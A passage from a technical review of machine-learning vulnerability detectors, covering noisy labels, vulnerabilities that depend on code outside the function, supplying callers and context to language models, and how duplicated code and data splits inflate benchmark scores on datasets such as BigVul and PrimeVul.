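This is doubtful because people find flaws where they look and with the tools they have. Popular projects get more attention than obscure ones, and a fuzzer readily finds inputs that crash a program but won't detect a missing permission check unless someone configures it to check for one. Some Linux kernel flaws are found within weeks and others only after many years, so the flaws known on any given date probably include too many that are easy to find.

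If the chance of discovery varies, c depends on x. Imagine two functions that are each 50% likely to be vulnerable. One is in a heavily tested image parser, where people have found 60% of the flaws, and the other is in a little-used driver, where they have found 10%. A perfectly trained classifier would score the first 0.30 and the second 0.05, and no single value of c can correct both. Reviewers who followed these scores would check the parser first, although the driver function is just as likely to be vulnerable and the driver has been examined far less.

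*Expected Exploitability* (2021) supports this concern with evidence from a related problem, predicting which vulnerabilities will get a working exploit. Many of its "not exploited" labels may be wrong because an exploit can exist without being published. The paper simulated such errors for one weakness type or product at a time, including Linux and Windows, and they reduced an ordinary classifier's performance more in some cases than in others.

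Positive-unlabelled learning also requires the vulnerable labels to be right. Given the audit's results, that is a reasonable assumption for PrimeVul but not for BigVul. PILOT's own results show that some of Devign's vulnerable labels are wrong too. Wen and colleagues manually checked 200 functions on which PILOT disagreed with the recorded label and found that 23 labels were wrong. Four of the 23 functions were empty and 19 were unimplemented. An empty function can't contain a flaw, so at least those four must have been labelled vulnerable. The reviewers did not judge the other 177 labels wrong.

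TROVON, described in *Learning from what we know* (2022), has another way to avoid unverified non-vulnerable labels. It trains only on components known to have been vulnerable and their repaired versions, so it doesn't need to assume that untouched code is safe. In tests on Linux, OpenSSL and Wireshark, it improved MCC over earlier techniques by 41% with clean training data and 36% with realistic, noisy data. It still assumes that repaired code is safe, although some of VulSpot's repaired functions later needed another security fix.

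## Vulnerabilities that depend on code outside the function

Even a correct label is hard to learn from if the facts behind it aren't in the function. CVE-2021-29599 is a flaw of this kind in TensorFlow Lite, a library that runs machine-learning models on phones and other small devices. DiverseVul labels this function vulnerable (shortened and simplified here):

```cpp
TfLiteStatus ResizeOutputTensors(..., input, int num_splits) {
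    int size = SizeOfDimension(input, axis);
    if (size % num_splits != 0) return kTfLiteError;   // uneven split
    int slice = size / num_splits;
    // ...
}
```

The function divides a block of data into `num_splits` equal parts. If `num_splits` is zero, the program crashes on the line that checks for an even split, because that check computes a remainder, which requires dividing by `num_splits`. But `num_splits` comes from the function's callers, and Risse and colleagues point out that every caller may already rule out zero.

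Suppose the only caller contains these lines, invented for illustration:

```cpp
int n = read_int(model_file);                 // A
if (n < 1) return kTfLiteError;               // B
return ResizeOutputTensors(..., input, n);    // C
```

The value enters the program at line A, from a file an attacker may have written. Line C passes it on as `num_splits`, which the remainder operation uses. This path is the data flow. The control flow is A, then B, then either the early return or C.

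*Learning to Focus* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines the two kinds of link that make up such a path. A statement has a data dependence on another if it uses a variable that the other set, as C uses the `n` from A. It has a control dependence on a condition that decides whether it runs, as C depends on the check in B.

Line B prevents zero from reaching the division. Without it, an attacker can crash the program, even though `ResizeOutputTensors` is unchanged. This is a context-dependent vulnerability, which can be recognised only with information from outside the function. A function-level model gives the function the same score with or without line B, so its answer is wrong in one of the two cases.

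### Where models lose the path

A model can also lose a path that lies entirely within one function if the function exceeds the model's input limit. Zheng and colleagues note that when a token model's limit cuts off the flaw, training on the rest of the function teaches the model that harmless code is vulnerable.

Sometimes the dataset has already removed the flaw, as in BigVul's entry 177956, the 23-line extract of a 129-line function mentioned earlier. Zhang and Chen found that the extract compiles and runs without error. No model could find the flaw in the extract, however long its input limit, but a model that flags the extract still gets credit for a detection.

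Graph networks have a limit on distance instead of length. In each layer, a node v combines its own vector with information from its neighbours:

hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = U(hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾, Σ M(hᵤ⁽ᵏ⁾))

Here hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ is node v's vector after k layers, the sum runs over its neighbours u, and M and U are functions that the network learns. Each layer moves information along one edge, so after k layers a node's vector depends only on nodes at most k edges away. If a division is ten edges from the assignment that set its divisor, the division's vector in a six-layer network does not depend on that assignment.

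The network classifies the sum of the node vectors. This sum may show that the function contains both a suspicious assignment and a division, but it is much less likely to show that the division uses the assigned value. Adding layers lets each vector include information from more distant nodes, but it also mixes in more unrelated code. Data-flow edges help more because they link the place where a variable gets its value directly to the places that use it.

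None of this gives a model information from outside the function. A graph of `ResizeOutputTensors` alone has no edge from a caller to `num_splits`, and it contains the name `SizeOfDimension` but not that function's code.

### How often the answer lies outside

In their label audit, Risse and colleagues judged 151 functions to be truly vulnerable. They found that a reader could not recognise any of these vulnerabilities from the function's own code alone. The table lists the kinds of outside information that the functions depended on, with the range of each kind's share across the three datasets.

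| What the vulnerability depends on | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another function that this one calls | 43–52% | CVE-2019-14816: a buffer overflow that depends on what `cfg80211_find_vendor_ie` returns |
| An argument from the caller | 40–47% | CVE-2013-6800: a crash if the caller passes a null pointer |
| A global variable or macro | 2–10% | CVE-2014-8158: an overflow that depends on whether the macro `HAVE_VLA` is defined |
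| A type declaration | 0–3% | CVE-2013-0892: an integer overflow that depends on the size of a menu item |
| The system the program runs on | 0–3% | A flaw that needs a certain file to be present |

The two reviewers agreed on 98% of the functions, and the published kappa is 0.96. That kappa is oddly high, because when two reviewers put almost everything in one class, they would agree almost as often by chance, and kappa would be near zero. The published value makes sense if the calculation covered all 300 functions in the audit, including the half that the reviewers had already ruled out. In that case, they initially disagreed on only about six functions.

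The criterion is also strict. Most reviewers would want to fix a function that copies a string into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. Under this criterion, the flaw still counts as context-dependent, because every caller might pass only short strings. The result therefore shows that a function's text is almost never enough to determine whether the function is vulnerable, though the text may still be informative.

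Risse and colleagues also took 30 functions labelled non-vulnerable from each dataset and tried to invent a reasonable context in which each would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. For `HTTP_Clone`, a function from the web cache Varnish, they wrote a small program in which the function dereferences a null pointer and crashes.

Static analysis researchers have long dealt with this problem. One solution is to attach a precondition to a function, such as `num_splits != 0`, and check that every caller meets it. The function's code then only needs to show which precondition is necessary, and the rest of the analysis examines code elsewhere in the program.

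### Does this make function-level scores worthless?

Risse and colleagues conclude that high scores on these datasets are no evidence that a model can detect vulnerabilities. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a function makes a program vulnerable depends on the function and on the program around it.
2. For nearly all functions in the popular datasets, vulnerable or not, the function's text leaves the answer open.
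3. A function-level detector receives only that text.
4. It therefore cannot establish whether these functions are vulnerable.
5. Detectors score highly on them anyway, so the scores must come from something else, such as features that happen to go with the label.
6. A high score is therefore no evidence of detection.

A simple classifier given only word counts came close to the best published scores on BigVul and Devign, which supports step 5.

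The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5, because partial information can still rank functions by risk. Write p(x) for the probability that a function with text x is vulnerable, c for a possible context, and v(x, c) for 1 if the function is vulnerable in that context and 0 if it isn't. Then

p(x) = Σ P(c | x) v(x, c)

where the sum runs over all contexts. A function-level model with unlimited, correctly labelled data would learn p(x). Imagine that one in five functions that divide by an unchecked parameter receives a zero from some caller, compared with one in 500 functions that check it first. The text doesn't settle any single case, but a reviewer who starts with the unchecked divisions will find flaws 100 times as often.

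The same formula limits how well such a model can do. If it flags every unchecked division, four out of five alarms are false, and it can't improve on that unless the text contains some other clue to the context. Risse and colleagues list an F1 of 96.46% as the best published result on BigVul. A model couldn't score that high by judging risk from the text if the text leaves most cases uncertain. Risk ranking could therefore explain a modest score, but the highest scores remain suspicious.

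Tests on pairs of functions help distinguish between the two explanations. A vulnerable function and its repaired version usually have the same callers, so they differ mainly in the repair. A model that ranks risk sensibly should give the version without the check a higher score. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues described earlier, UniXcoder classified both versions correctly in only 1.6% of pairs. A pair counted as correct only if the two scores fell on opposite sides of a threshold, so the model may have ranked more pairs correctly, but the result gives little reason to think that it was using the information in the text.

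Another problem is that the 82 invented contexts may never occur. Many C functions crash when passed a null pointer, and their developers rely on callers not to pass one. Risse and colleagues showed that v(x, c) is 1 for at least one context, but they did not estimate P(c | x), the probability of that context. If the dangerous contexts are rare, p(x) is close to zero for most of the 82 functions, and a model that classifies them as non-vulnerable will nearly always be right.

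The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a high score means a model is finding flaws. Some models may still rank risk usefully, but a function-level score can't show that either, because a model can get the same score by relying on accidental features.

Risse and colleagues suggest letting a model decline to answer when the function's text isn't enough to decide. By their count, it would have to decline for every vulnerable function in the sample. A more useful suggestion is to have the model state when the function would be vulnerable, for instance by writing a small program that triggers the flaw, and then check whether the real program meets that condition. The strongest version is a test case that exploits the flaw in the real program.

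### Where the repair is and where the damage happens

The labels are based on the assumption that a vulnerability belongs to one function. In *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on 769 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. For each one, they located the statements that the patch changed and the statement that triggers the vulnerability, which is the first to put the program into an incorrect state. In 24.3% of cases, the patched statements and the triggering statement were in different functions. The path between them ran through 2.8 functions on average, counting both ends.

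For example, the patch for CVE-2015-8662 adds a check to FFmpeg's `ff_dwt_decode`, but the out-of-bounds access happens in `dwt_decode53`, which `ff_dwt_decode` calls. The usual labelling rule marks only `ff_dwt_decode` as vulnerable, so a model can learn this label without connecting the missing check to the out-of-bounds access.

Li, Li and colleagues also conclude that detectors do worse on vulnerabilities that cross functions. They trained five detectors on ReVeal's data and set each threshold so that the detector missed 20% of the functions needing a patch. F1 was 53–56% for vulnerabilities that cross functions and 60–61% for those that don't.

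These scores don't support the conclusion, because the detectors were close to guessing on both groups. They flagged 75–82% of the functions that needed a patch and 73–84% of those that didn't. The published rates imply that about 40% of the test functions were vulnerable in the first group and 48% in the second. Flagging 80% of functions at random would therefore give F1 scores of about 53% and 60%, close to the detectors' scores. The gap between the groups' scores comes almost entirely from their different shares of vulnerable functions.

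*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset, defines relevant code more broadly, as everything needed to explain how a vulnerability arises, how the bad value travels and where it does damage. The dataset contains this code for 1,000 vulnerabilities, and in 59.7% of cases it goes beyond the code that the patch changed.

The three figures (24%, 60% and 100%) are compatible because they use different criteria. The patch and the crash for CVE-2021-29599 are in the same function, so Li, Li and colleagues' criterion would not count it as crossing functions, yet nobody can confirm the flaw without seeing a caller. The 60% figure falls in between because it depends on how much code is needed to explain the flaw. It is probably the most useful of the three for choosing what to show a detector.

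### Tracking values within and across functions

One remedy is to work out the data flow before training and give it to the model. DeepDFA does this by imitating the compiler analysis mentioned earlier, which is called reaching definitions. For every statement s, a compiler computes two sets:

in(s) = the union of out(q) over all statements q that can run just before s

out(s) = gen(s) ∪ (in(s) − kill(s))

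The set gen(s) contains the assignment that s makes, if any, and kill(s) contains the earlier assignments that it overwrites. The compiler repeats the calculation until the sets stop changing. Take this fragment:

```c
int d = 0;
if (ready) d = count();
x = total / d;
```

Both assignments to `d` can reach the last line, including the one that sets it to zero, so the analysis reveals a possible division by zero. It reveals much less about `num_splits`, a parameter that the function never assigns.

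DeepDFA's measured gains are inconsistent. In Zhang and Chen's experiments on BigVul with corrected labels, its F1 was more than 40 points higher than those of the other two graph models, Devign and ReVeal. But when Zhang and Chen trained the models on merged data from three datasets, DeepDFA had the lowest F1 of all five detectors, at 19.4%, compared with 24.3% for Devign and 20.9% for ReVeal. If DeepDFA's features captured data flow in a generally useful way, it should have kept its advantage on the merged data.

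Another remedy is slicing. A backward slice keeps the statements that can affect a chosen statement, and a forward slice keeps those it can affect. FocusVul, a system by Zheng and colleagues, uses the lines that past fixes changed to train a model that predicts which lines of a function are relevant to a vulnerability. It then takes slices around the predicted lines and discards the rest of the function. F1 was on average 164% higher, in relative terms, than with other ways of choosing the input, and training took 19% less computation. Slicing this way helps with long inputs and irrelevant code, but the slices stay within one function, so they can't include code from its callers.

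A backward slice across functions, starting from the remainder operation in `ResizeOutputTensors`, would include lines A, B and C of the caller, which is everything needed to decide whether the code is vulnerable. As Risse and colleagues note, though, somebody first has to choose the starting statement, and that is already part of finding the flaw. Starting from every division in a program may be practical when looking for divisions by zero, but for a missing permission check there is often no single operation to search for.

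Slicing across functions is also error-prone. VulTrigger, a tool by Li, Li and colleagues, starts from a known patch and traces the affected variables to the statement that triggers the vulnerability. It found the right statement for 69.8% of the vulnerabilities, but it missed 58.2% of those that cross functions. Some variables were related only implicitly, and the tool's parser handled some complicated statements incorrectly. A detector would face the same difficulties and would have no patch to start from.

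### Giving language models the surrounding code

Language models can now process far more than one function, so an obvious step is to include the function's callers and the functions it calls. *VULPO* (2025) describes a case where this worked. In CVE-2025-21982, a Linux driver calls `devm_kasprintf` and uses the result without checking for a null pointer. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, consistently classified the code as safe when it was given only the driver's function. It identified the missing check once the prompt included `devm_kasprintf` and the function it calls, which can return null when memory runs out.

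Adding such code indiscriminately doesn't help. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models twice, first on functions alone and then with callers, called functions and global variables appended. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, function only | Accuracy, with added code |
|---|---|---|---|
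| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 53.2% | 52.5% |
| PrimeVul | UniXcoder | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| TitanVul | CodeBERT | 54.4% | 53.9% |
| TitanVul | UniXcoder | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| CleanVul | CodeBERT | 55.7% | 52.5% |
| CleanVul | UniXcoder | 58.2% | 55.2% |

Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, but CodeBERT's F1 on PrimeVul rose from 55.6% to 59.8% because the model flagged more functions, both vulnerable and safe. The function and its context had to fit into 1,024 tokens, so much of the added code was probably cut off.

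PrimeVul contains some vulnerabilities that can't be detected without code from outside the function. In CVE-2021-46666, a crash in the MariaDB database, the entire body of the vulnerable function is `return true;`. The return value indicates whether an expression is constant, and it is sometimes wrong. The crash happens when the query optimiser relies on that wrong value, so a model would need the optimiser's code as input to detect the flaw.

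Li, Zhang and colleagues then built CPRVul, a system that selects which context to include. A language model writes a short security profile of each caller, called function and global variable, and scores its relevance. The highest-scoring items go into the prompt. They also fine-tuned language models on written explanations of why functions are or aren't vulnerable. On a balanced test from PrimeVul, CPRVul reached 67.8% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for UniXcoder, which saw only the function. The two systems use different models as well as different inputs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. In a further test, the selected context didn't help without the training on explanations.

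In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) varied only the prompt given to four commercial language models. Each prompt contained a vulnerable function alone, with the functions it calls, or with its callers. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 97–99% of the functions in every setting. GPT-4.1 Mini's rate fell from 74% to 54% when the prompt included called functions, and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 88% to 77% when it included callers.

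All the functions in this experiment were vulnerable, so it measures only recall. A model that called every function vulnerable would score 100%. The extra code may have made the GPT models worse at spotting flaws, or it may have made them less likely to flag any function, vulnerable or safe, which could improve their results on ordinary code. Only a test that included safe functions could distinguish between these explanations.

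Sun and colleagues ran such a test on the vulnerable and repaired versions of each program. They gave four language models either just the code changed by the patch or all the code needed to explain the vulnerability. When the explanation required code beyond the patch, including that code raised F1 by 7.5 to 13.0 points. The share of pairs in which a model reported the flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one rose by 5.9 to 15.8 points. This is the best evidence so far that the same model detects more when it has the right context.

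However, the context was unusually well chosen. A language model collected it by starting from the patched lines and the public reports about the CVE, then querying a static analyser for related code. This context contained 97.4% of the statements essential to the vulnerability, in a median of 2,200 tokens. Adding whole files, or every function within one or two calls, produced contexts 3 to 100 times as long that covered fewer of these statements. Sun and colleagues cite a function in an older benchmark, JitVul, that has 67 direct callers and called functions, only one of which matters. A detector in ordinary use has no patch or CVE report to guide the selection, so its gain from context would probably be smaller.

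GPT-5.5 also judged whether each report described the right flaw. It agreed with human reviewers on 66% to 78% of the reports, depending on which model wrote them. Human reviewers ranked the four models in the same order on a sample, but the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

Context helped most with flaws that involve a sequence of operations, such as using memory after releasing it or releasing it twice, and least with flaws centred on one operation, such as a wrong calculation. The release and later use of memory are often in different functions, which may help explain why CodeT5 found so few use-after-free errors in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

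Callers may be the hardest context to supply. Li, Zhang and colleagues extracted 187,170 called functions for 23,904 target functions, an average of almost eight each, but only 19,858 callers. At least a sixth of the target functions must have had no caller in the data, probably in part because C programs often call functions through pointers that static analysis can't resolve. VulSpot, Ouchebara and Dupont's dataset for controlled experiments on context, includes called functions, types, macros and global variables but no callers. Yet arguments from callers were the deciding factor in 40–47% of the vulnerabilities that Risse and colleagues examined.

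Some models can find part of this context themselves. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had language-model agents search an open-source program for unknown flaws, using either a minimal prompt or a detailed one that included a map of which functions call which. With the detailed prompt, the number of security findings, weighted by severity, rose by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, a small model, by 36% for GLM-5.1 and by 20% for Composer-2.5. For GPT-5.5 it rose by 2%, less than the normal variation between runs.

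The prompt and the map changed together, so the gains can't be credited to context alone. GPT-5.5's result still contrasts with Sun and colleagues' finding that the same model benefited from added context when it could see only the code in its prompt. A likely explanation is that a strong model needs the surrounding code as much as a weak one does, but can find it without a map when it can search the program.

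## Duplicated code and test sets that inflate scores

A model can label a test function correctly without seeing its callers or understanding the flaw if its training data included a copy of the function with the same label. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches the model during training, and it makes a detector look better on the test set than it will be on new code. The size of the effect varies enormously between datasets, and copies matter very little for BigVul, the dataset whose high scores most need explaining.

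### What counts as a copy

A code clone is a piece of code identical or nearly identical to another. Croft and colleagues use the four standard types:

- Type 1 clones differ only in spacing, layout and comments.
- Type 2 clones may also differ in names and literal values, for example if one calls its array `buf` and the other `data`.
- Type 3 clones may also have statements added, changed or removed.
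- Type 4 clones do the same thing with different code, such as two functions that sort a list by different methods.

The repaired `get_value` is a type 3 clone of the flawed one, because the fix changes a single condition. A tool that removed every type 3 clone would throw away the examples that best show what the flaw is. Croft and colleagues therefore counted two type 3 clones as duplicates only when they had the same label.

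Duplicates within the training set give the repeated function extra weight. Duplicates within the test set count one answer several times, which can raise or lower the score, as Yadav and Wilson (2025) point out in *R+R*. If a function appears in both sets, the model sees the test answer during training.

### Why software repeats itself

Croft and colleagues examined 30 groups of clones from each of four datasets to see where the clones came from. Many were successive versions of one function, taken from different points in a project's history. Others belonged to families of similar functions, such as one that starts a process and one that stops it. Developers had also copied functions into other files and renamed them. D2A also includes both FFmpeg and Libav, which are forks: one project began as a copy of the other.

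In Devign, 90% of entries have no clone with the same label, compared with 83% in BigVul, 16% in Juliet and 2% in D2A. Juliet's programs are small variations on a few patterns. D2A adds a function again each time the static analyser flags another line in it, so each distinct function has 57 duplicates on average.

Preparing the data for a model can create more copies. Some early detectors replaced names with placeholders such as `VAR1` and `FUNC1`, which turns type 2 clones into exact copies. They also cut functions into slices, and several starting points can produce the same slice. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, applied these methods to the ReVeal dataset and saw duplicates rise from 0.6% to about 26%. In Devign they rose from 0.2% to about 20%. (The 0.2% is far below the 10% implied by Croft's figure mainly because Croft's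 team also counted type 3 clones.)

### How copies raise recall

Let d be the share of vulnerable test functions that have a copy in the training set. Then

measured recall = d × recall on copies + (1 − d) × recall on new code

Croft and colleagues tested LineVul on D2A and found that recall fell from 0.630 to 0.049 when they removed the test functions that had a copy in training. LineVul therefore found fewer than one in 20 of the vulnerabilities it hadn't already seen. Since recall on copies can't exceed 1, at least 61% of the vulnerable functions in the full test set must have had a copy in training.

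They ran the same test on all four datasets, with five random splits of each:

| Dataset | Recall with copies | Recall without | Precision with copies | Precision without | MCC with copies | MCC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.765 | 0.762 | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | 0.428 | 0.399 | 0.680 | 0.651 | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| D2A | 0.630 | 0.049 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.774 | 0.141 |
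| Juliet | 0.945 | 0.799 | 0.939 | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.814 |

The D2A result comes from a cleaned version of the dataset, because LineVul learned nothing useful until the researchers removed entries with contradictory labels. On Devign, the small drop in recall is statistically significant, but the same paper reports a recall of 0.569 for LineVul on the unmodified data in another experiment. Recall evidently varies between sets of runs by much more than the three points that copies account for.

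BigVul's MCC barely moved, from 0.830 to 0.829, although a larger share of its entries have clones than in Devign. The formula helps to explain this. Copies add

d × (recall on copies − recall on new code)

to the measured recall, so they matter only if there are many of them and the model does much better on them. LineVul already found 76% of the vulnerable BigVul functions that had no copy in training. Suppose that d is 12.7%, the rate of exact copies that Ding and colleagues measured on another split of BigVul. Even perfect recall on the copies would then add only three points. Duplicates therefore don't explain BigVul's high scores, which owe more to wrong labels and perhaps to features that go with the label without being part of the flaw.

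Duplicates can inflate scores more in vulnerability repair, where a model has to write the corrected code. Yadav and Wilson retested VulRepair, which had a reported accuracy of 44%. Its accuracy was 13% when they removed the test functions that also appeared in training, and 9% when they removed those functions from the training set instead, though the second change also left the model with less training data.

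VulRepair's dataset merges BigVul and CVEfixes, which share many fixes, and 796 of its 1,615 distinct test examples were also in the training set. By the same formula, the model must have repaired about three-quarters of those 796 examples correctly. A repair counts as correct only if it matches the developer's text exactly, so remembering that text helps a great deal.

### Copies that simple checks miss

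Ding and colleagues searched the training sets of four datasets for exact copies of the vulnerable test functions, ignoring differences in spacing. They found copies of 18.9% of these functions in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign.

DiverseVul's figure is surprising because its builders had already removed duplicates using MD5, which computes a short code, or hash, from a text. Identical texts always get the same hash, so comparing hashes is a quick way to find exact copies. But one extra space changes the hash, so two copies that differ only in indentation both stay in the dataset.

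For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues deleted all spaces, tabs and line breaks before hashing each function, which brought the copy rate to zero. They also discarded any function whose hash was the same before and after the fixing commit, since the commit had only reformatted it.

This still leaves clones with a different comment or a renamed variable. Ouchebara and Dupont warn that near-duplicates cross from PrimeVul's training set to its test set. In their own dataset, VulSpot, they break each function into overlapping sequences of five tokens and compare the resulting sets, A and B:

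similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They treat two functions as near-duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.8. This finds many more clones than hashing, but it is strict for short functions because changing one token alters up to five sequences. A function of 50 tokens has 46 sequences. If a copy differs in one token, the similarity is 41/51, or 0.80. If it differs in two tokens that are far apart, the similarity is 36/56, or 0.64, and the method misses the copy.

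With a random split of VulSpot's C and C++ functions, 57% of the vulnerable test functions have a near-duplicate in the training set. For most of these (50% of all vulnerable test functions), the near-duplicate is the function's own repaired version, which has the opposite label, so a model that relied on resemblance would get them wrong. The 57% therefore can't be used as d in the formula, and the overlap might even lower a score. Splitting by commit keeps each function in the same set as its repaired version, and the share with a near-duplicate in training falls to 16%.

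### What each kind of split rules out

A random split also lets a model train on later code than it is tested on, which Ding and colleagues call time travel. For example, the training set might contain a function as repaired in 2021, while the test set contains the flawed version from before the repair. A random split can also separate functions that a developer fixed together because they shared the same mistake. Ding and colleagues found a QEMU commit whose functions had been split this way across the training, tuning and test sets. A model that has trained on some of these functions has an unfair advantage on the rest.

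A chronological split divides the examples by date. PrimeVul uses the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and it keeps functions from the same commit in the same set. A project-holdout split keeps whole projects out of training.

| Split | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by function | Only the use of the same entry for both training and testing | Copies, repaired versions, functions from the same commit, later code, familiar projects |
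| Random, by commit | Functions from one commit in both sets | Copies from other commits, later code, familiar projects |
| Chronological | Training on later fixes than those in the test | Copies of older code, familiar projects |
| Project holdout | Training on code from the tested projects' own repositories | Forks, code copied between projects, later fixes elsewhere |

Neither a chronological nor a project-holdout split removes copies by itself. For example, a model could train on FFmpeg and be tested on Libav because they count as different projects. Ouchebara and Dupont therefore apply their near-duplicate search to both splits. For the chronological split, this excluded 4,517 functions from the tuning and test sets.

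Splitting by date can also change the mix of projects in the test set. The Linux kernel project has published thousands of CVEs a year since 2024, so 1,211 of the 1,548 vulnerable functions in VulSpot's chronological test set come from the kernel. A good score on that set would mostly reflect performance on Linux code.

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) compared ways of splitting about 30,600 Java methods into training and test sets. UniXcoder's F1 fell from 0.446 with a random split to 0.171 with a chronological one. GraphCodeBERT, a version of CodeBERT that also learns from data flow, fell from 0.343 to 0.097, and CodeBERT fell from 0.422 to zero. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B hardly changed, from 0.341 to 0.335. All four models also did worse when the test set contained only unseen projects.

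These drops don't measure leakage alone. The chronological test set contains 12,139 methods, which leaves at most 60% of the data for training. CodeBERT's zero also depends on the threshold. It gave no method a probability above 0.5, so it flagged none, but it may still have ranked vulnerable methods above safe ones.

It can also be reasonable to leave some copies in the test set, because real programs contain them. A program that includes an old copy of a library may well have that library's flaws, so a detector that recognises the copy is useful. But a clone search can find such copies without any training, so recall on new code better measures what a trained detector adds.

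### PrimeVul's fall from 68% to 3%

Ding and colleagues report the best-known result in this area. When trained on BigVul, StarCoder2, a code model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. When trained on PrimeVul, it scored 18.05% on PrimeVul. The 3.09% therefore measures how poorly a detector trained on BigVul carries over to PrimeVul, and the 18.05% measures how well the model learned PrimeVul itself.

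The table gives results for all five open models in percent, with the training set before the arrow and the test set after it. The last three columns show each model's recall with its false positive rate capped at 0.5%.

| Model | F1, BigVul → BigVul | F1, BigVul → PrimeVul | F1, PrimeVul → PrimeVul | Capped recall, BigVul → BigVul | Capped recall, BigVul → PrimeVul | Capped recall, PrimeVul → PrimeVul |
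|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.9 | 5.8 | 19.7 | 22.7 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| CodeBERT | 62.9 | 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 11.2 |
| UniXcoder | 65.5 | 1.9 | 21.4 | 37.7 | 4.9 | 10.8 |
| StarCoder2 | 68.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 | 30.9 | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 19.6 | 38.3 | 4.3 | 8.5 |

Some of the fall in F1 occurs because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul. About 5.8% of BigVul's functions are labelled vulnerable, compared with 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set. StarCoder2's accuracy and F1 on BigVul imply a recall of about 71% and a false positive rate of about 2.2%. If both stayed the same on PrimeVul's test set, F1 would be about 56%, so the rarity of vulnerable functions explains roughly 12 of the 65 points.

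The threshold was also badly placed for the new data. The published scores imply that the BigVul-trained StarCoder2 flagged only about 83 of PrimeVul's 25,911 test functions, of which about 12 were vulnerable. Capped recall avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the base rate and its threshold is reset for each test. It still falls from 31% to 3%, or to 10% after training on PrimeVul, so most of the decline is real.

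The cause of the drop is much less clear. Ding and colleagues changed several things at once: PrimeVul has stricter labels than BigVul, no exact copies, a chronological split, and a different mix of projects and flaws. Copies are probably a minor cause, because removing them from BigVul had little effect on LineVul's score. Labels are probably a major one, because in Zhang and Chen's experiments, correcting only BigVul's test labels lowered the F1 scores of CodeT5 and LineVul by more than 26 points each. The drop is good evidence that BigVul scores are misleading, but it doesn't measure the effect of leakage.

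### Testing on whole programs

Most test sets, including PrimeVul's, contain only functions from code that a security fix touched, but a company scanning its own software would run the detector on all of it. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) introduces Real-Vul, a dataset that imitates this using code from ten large projects, including Linux and Chromium.

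The researchers took the vulnerable functions from BigVul and put those from the earliest 80% of fixes in the training set. All other functions came from two complete snapshots of each project, one taken after its last training fix and one after its last test fix. They call these functions "uncertain" because some may have unreported flaws. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 uncertain ones, so known vulnerable functions make up 0.12% of it.

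LineVul, trained on BigVul in the usual way, had a precision of 96% and an F1 of 90% on BigVul's test data. On Real-Vul, its precision fell to 1% and its F1 to 2%. Its recall rose from 84% to 90%, but it produced 114,629 false alarms.

The lower base rate alone would have caused much of the drop in precision. LineVul's scores on BigVul imply a false positive rate of about 0.2%, which would give a precision of about 32% at Real-Vul's base rate. The rest of the drop came from LineVul's false positive rate on Real-Vul, which was 12.6%, almost 60 times as high. BigVul's non-vulnerable functions all come from files that a fixing commit changed, and LineVul apparently performs far worse on other code.

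Chakraborty and colleagues then trained LineVul on Real-Vul. When trained on all the training data, it found no vulnerabilities. When trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain functions, it had 99% recall and 11% precision, for an F1 of 20%. At a base rate of 0.12%, that recall and precision imply a false positive rate of only 1%. The retrained LineVul was excellent by this measure, since the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of about 92% on BigVul.

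There are good reasons to doubt that. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.514 for the retrained model, hardly better than guessing, yet a model with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate must have an AUROC of at least 0.98. At least one of these figures is wrong. The model may also have learned small differences in how the two data sources present code, because the vulnerable functions came from BigVul and the others from fresh copies of the projects.

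Real-Vul also shows how copies can remain after a chronological split. A function that nobody edited between the two snapshots appears in both, with the same label. This overlap is realistic for a company that rescans its own program after every release, but it makes the task too easy as a test of how a detector handles new code.

Even a low cap on the false positive rate can allow many false alarms when a detector scans whole programs. On Real-Vul's test set, the 0.5% cap that Ding and colleagues propose would allow 4,566. If CodeBERT kept the 11.2% recall it had under that cap, it would find 124 vulnerable functions, with about 37 false alarms for each one. For half of its alarms to be real at that recall, its false positive rate would have to be below 0.014%. A fixed cap helps compare detectors across datasets with different base rates, but a sensible level depends on how much code there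 is to scan.

### Test examples in pretraining data

Splits control only the fine-tuning data. A language model's pretraining data may already include the test functions, the CVE reports and the fixes. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, note that when a developer doesn't disclose its training data, nobody can assume that a test set is new to the model. Leakage is relevant to 90 of the datasets they reviewed, but it is not addressed in 49 of them.

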